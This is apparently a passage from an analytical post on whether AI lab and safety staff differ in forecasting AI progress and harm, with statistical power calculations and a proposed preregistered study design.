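Differences in forecasting experience can produce a gap unrelated to AI. The BIN model implies that if safety staff had less practice than lab staff, noise in their forecasts of rare events could make them look alarmist. A study could give everyone questions about elections, weather or commodity prices, then compare lab and safety staff who did equally well on them. If the gap on AI questions disappears, experience explains it better than bias does.

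Murphy and colleagues grouped the members of the public on their panel by their accuracy in other studies, and neither the accurate nor the inaccurate group systematically expected more AI progress. This is only a modest reason to doubt that forecasting skill affects whether people expect faster or slower progress, because lab and safety staff know far more about AI than the public does.

### Public statements and private beliefs

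Leaders of frontier labs have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and Murphy and colleagues report that most of the experts on their panel rejected such dates. Lab leaders may be exaggerating for investors or may sincerely expect faster progress. The panel's overall results can't show which, because most of its experts don't work for these companies. The Forecasting Research Institute could compare the panel's lab employees with the chief executives of their companies, but a difference might only mean that executives are more optimistic than engineers.

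The best evidence would be a public and a private forecast from the same person at about the same time. Lawsuits may produce such pairs. An investor has sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, alleging that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made the Gemini 3.5 Pro model seem on track while its training results were disappointing (Law360's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag*). This is still only an allegation, but if internal documents confirmed it, they would show public posturing. If they instead showed that Pichai had believed the launch would go well, misplaced confidence would be the better explanation.

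Companies may already hold much larger collections of private forecasts. Google ran an internal prediction market that gathered over 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees in about a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Most are confidential because they concern Google's plans. Once a product is on sale, Google could let researchers compare internal forecasts of its launch with what executives said publicly in the month the forecasts were made. Even in an internal market, employees may be reluctant to bet against a manager's project, so these forecasts aren't necessarily candid.

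If lab employees forecast more progress or less harm in public than in private, they are posturing. If their public and private forecasts are equally wrong in their employer's favor, posturing can't explain the error, and bias becomes more likely.

### Who pays for the tournaments and benchmarks

Organisations with an interest in the results pay for much of the measurement. Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 project on AI risk and a Metaculus tournament, and it funded the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel together with a donor named Craig Falls. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and grades the OpenAI-Proof test.

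A funder's choice of questions can unintentionally shape the results. If a safety philanthropist pays for a hundred questions about capabilities and five about accidents, the data will provide plenty of evidence on whether sceptics underestimated progress but very little on whether safety groups exaggerated harm.

The panel's published results give some reassurance about Open Philanthropy's influence as funder. One headline finding is that experts expect much slower progress than lab leaders do, and a funder trying to raise alarm would be unlikely to promote that. Arvind Narayanan, a critic of existential risk estimates, co-wrote the panel's paper. His involvement makes it less likely that the project reflects only the funder's views, but the author list doesn't show how much influence each person had over the questions.

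A lab that pays for a benchmark can affect the outcome more directly. If OpenAI's models had trained on FrontierMath problems, their scores would rise faster than their general ability, and people who forecast rapid progress would look more accurate than they were. Epoch AI withheld 50 problems from OpenAI, so it can check for this by comparing scores on those problems with scores on equally hard ones that OpenAI has. A score of 40% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so this check would reveal only a large unfair advantage.

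A study could have people with opposite interests each write half of the forecasting questions. If safety staff look alarmist only on the questions lab staff wrote, the choice of questions probably explains the gap. If they look equally alarmist on both halves, it probably doesn't.

### How many questions a study needs

Most AI questions depend on the same few years of progress, so forty of them provide far less evidence than forty unrelated ones. If every pair of questions has the same correlation, ρ, then n questions are worth

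effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For 40 questions and a correlation of 0.2, this is 40 ÷ 8.8, or about 4.5 independent questions.

The effective number determines how small a gap the study can detect. Suppose lab staff's average forecast minus safety staff's average forecast varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the gap has to be at least

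smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × 0.15 / √(effective number)

This is about 7 percentage points with 40 independent questions and about 20 with 4.5. The true figure for 4.5 would be somewhat worse, because the formula assumes that the researchers know how much the gap varies, and 4.5 questions are too few to estimate that well.

Adding similar questions hardly helps. If all the questions have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, they are worth fewer than five independent questions, however many there are. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) lists diversity among the requirements for a good question set, because correlated questions reduce statistical power. If the 40 questions came from eight unrelated batches of five, with a correlation of 0.2 only within each batch, they would be worth about 22 independent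 questions, and the smallest detectable gap would fall to 9 points.

These figures concern whether the groups disagree. Showing which group is wrong is harder, because it depends on each group's own signed error, which varies much more than the gap between them. For events with a 20% chance, the standard deviation of that error is about 0.4 per question. Even with 40 independent questions, a study could detect a slant only if it was at least 18 percentage points, or more than 50 if errors had a correlation of 0.2 across questions. A study of ordinary size could therefore find that safety staff expect more incidents than lab staff without showing whose forecasts were closer to the truth.

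### A preregistered study

In a preregistered study, researchers publish their questions, methods and standards of proof before they see the data. A suitable study could run for three years and include 240 questions, 60 in each of four classes: capability, adoption and revenue, incident or harm, and policy. That is about seven a month, slightly more than in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. If each class had 12 unrelated batches of five questions, the study could detect within-class gaps of about 7 points between groups, and slants of about 19 points in one group's forecasts.

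Unrelated batches will be hard to find for capability questions but easier to find for questions about harm, which could cover court rulings, self-driving car crashes, hospital errors and fraud. AI can help write the questions. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to produce 1,499 questions from news articles and company forecasts, including 150 about court cases and investigations and 337 about regulation and policy. About 29% resolved "yes", often enough to be informative. The questions covered current affairs better than science or technology, so people would probably have to write most of the capability questions.

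**Participants and affiliation.** The study needs perhaps 60 people each from frontier labs, safety groups and universities, plus superforecasters for comparison. Sixty lab employees would be three times the number on the panel from five leading AI companies. At the panel's response rate for industry staff, recruiting them would take about 1,700 invitations.

Every three months, each participant would report their employer, role, sources of research funding and shares in AI companies. Shares matter because someone who left OpenAI for a university may still own part of the company. Researchers would look up each employer's funders in public records, and two coders who couldn't see the forecasts would independently classify every participant.

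A professor may have a part-time job at a lab and a grant from Coefficient Giving. Putting this person in a single category would discard one of those ties, so the researchers should record each tie in its own column. The main comparison should use only people with one kind of tie. A second analysis would include everyone and estimate the effect of each tie separately. When people change jobs, their earlier forecasts should still be assigned to the employer they had at the time.

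**Private and public forecasts.** Each participant would answer a random half of the questions privately, and the study would publish their answers to the other half with their name and employer. Because each question would be public for some lab staff and private for others, researchers could compare the two sets of answers before the questions resolve. If lab employees' forecasts on a question typically differ by 20 points, a study with 60 employees and 240 questions could detect an average difference of about one point between public and private forecasts. This makes posturing much easier to detect than bias. However, a name on a research website attracts less attention than an interview with investors, so the study would probably underestimate how much executives posture. Some labs may also forbid their staff to publish forecasts, in which case those staff could join only the private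 part.

**Blind resolution.** Two people would settle each question by its published rule without seeing the forecasts or the participants' affiliations. In the project that Bosse and colleagues describe, checking a resolution by hand took 13 minutes on average, so two people checking 240 questions would need about 104 hours in total. That is little enough work that AI needn't make the final decision. The AI system in that project made four errors in a sample of 100, and in two of them it failed to cancel a question that nobody could properly settle. It also relied on models from Google and Anthropic, whose staff would be among the forecasters.

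**Thresholds.** The researchers would state in advance what result would justify each conclusion. The figures below are suggestions that fit the size of this study. Any difference required in the table should also have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero.

| Conclusion | Required result |
|---|---|
| The groups disagree | Their average private forecasts in a class differ by at least 10 points |
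| The groups don't differ much | The 95% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within 10 points of zero |
| A group's forecasts are slanted | Its mean signed error in a class is at least 20 points from zero, with the same sign in at least two of the three years |
| Inside information explains a lab's better scores | Its staff's advantage over outsiders is at least twice as large on their own lab's models as on rivals' models |
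| Control explains a lab's better scores | The advantage falls by at least half on questions the lab can't decide |
| Hiring explains a gap | At least three quarters of it existed a year before people joined |
| Experience explains a gap | It shrinks by at least half among people with equal scores on questions unrelated to AI |
| Staff are posturing | Their public forecasts are at least 5 points closer to what suits their employer than their private ones |
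| An employer or funder biases forecasts | Private forecasts are slanted in the direction that suits it, and people who join or gain its funding move at least 5 points further that way than similar people who don't, without becoming more accurate |

The last conclusion has the strictest requirements because it is the most serious accusation, and it is also the hardest to test. If 30 of the 180 lab, safety and university participants changed jobs in three years, perhaps ten would move from one of these groups to another, which is far too few for a test. Researchers could add people who forecast on Metaculus or in earlier tournaments before making such a move, if they agreed to disclose their employers.

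If a result meets none of the thresholds, the researchers should report that the cause is undetermined. This is the most likely outcome for any slant much smaller than 20 points, even if the slant is real.
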